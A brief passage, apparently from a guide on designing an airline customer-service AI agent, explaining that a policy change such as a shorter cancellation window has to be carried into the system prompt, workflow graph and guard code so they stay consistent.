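Every layer also has to change with the policy. If the airline shortens its cancellation window from 24 hours to 12, it must update the system prompt, the workflow graph and any guard code. If it doesn't update the prompt, the agent may promise a refund that the guard then blocks. An outdated guard will let through the agent's mistakes about the new limit.
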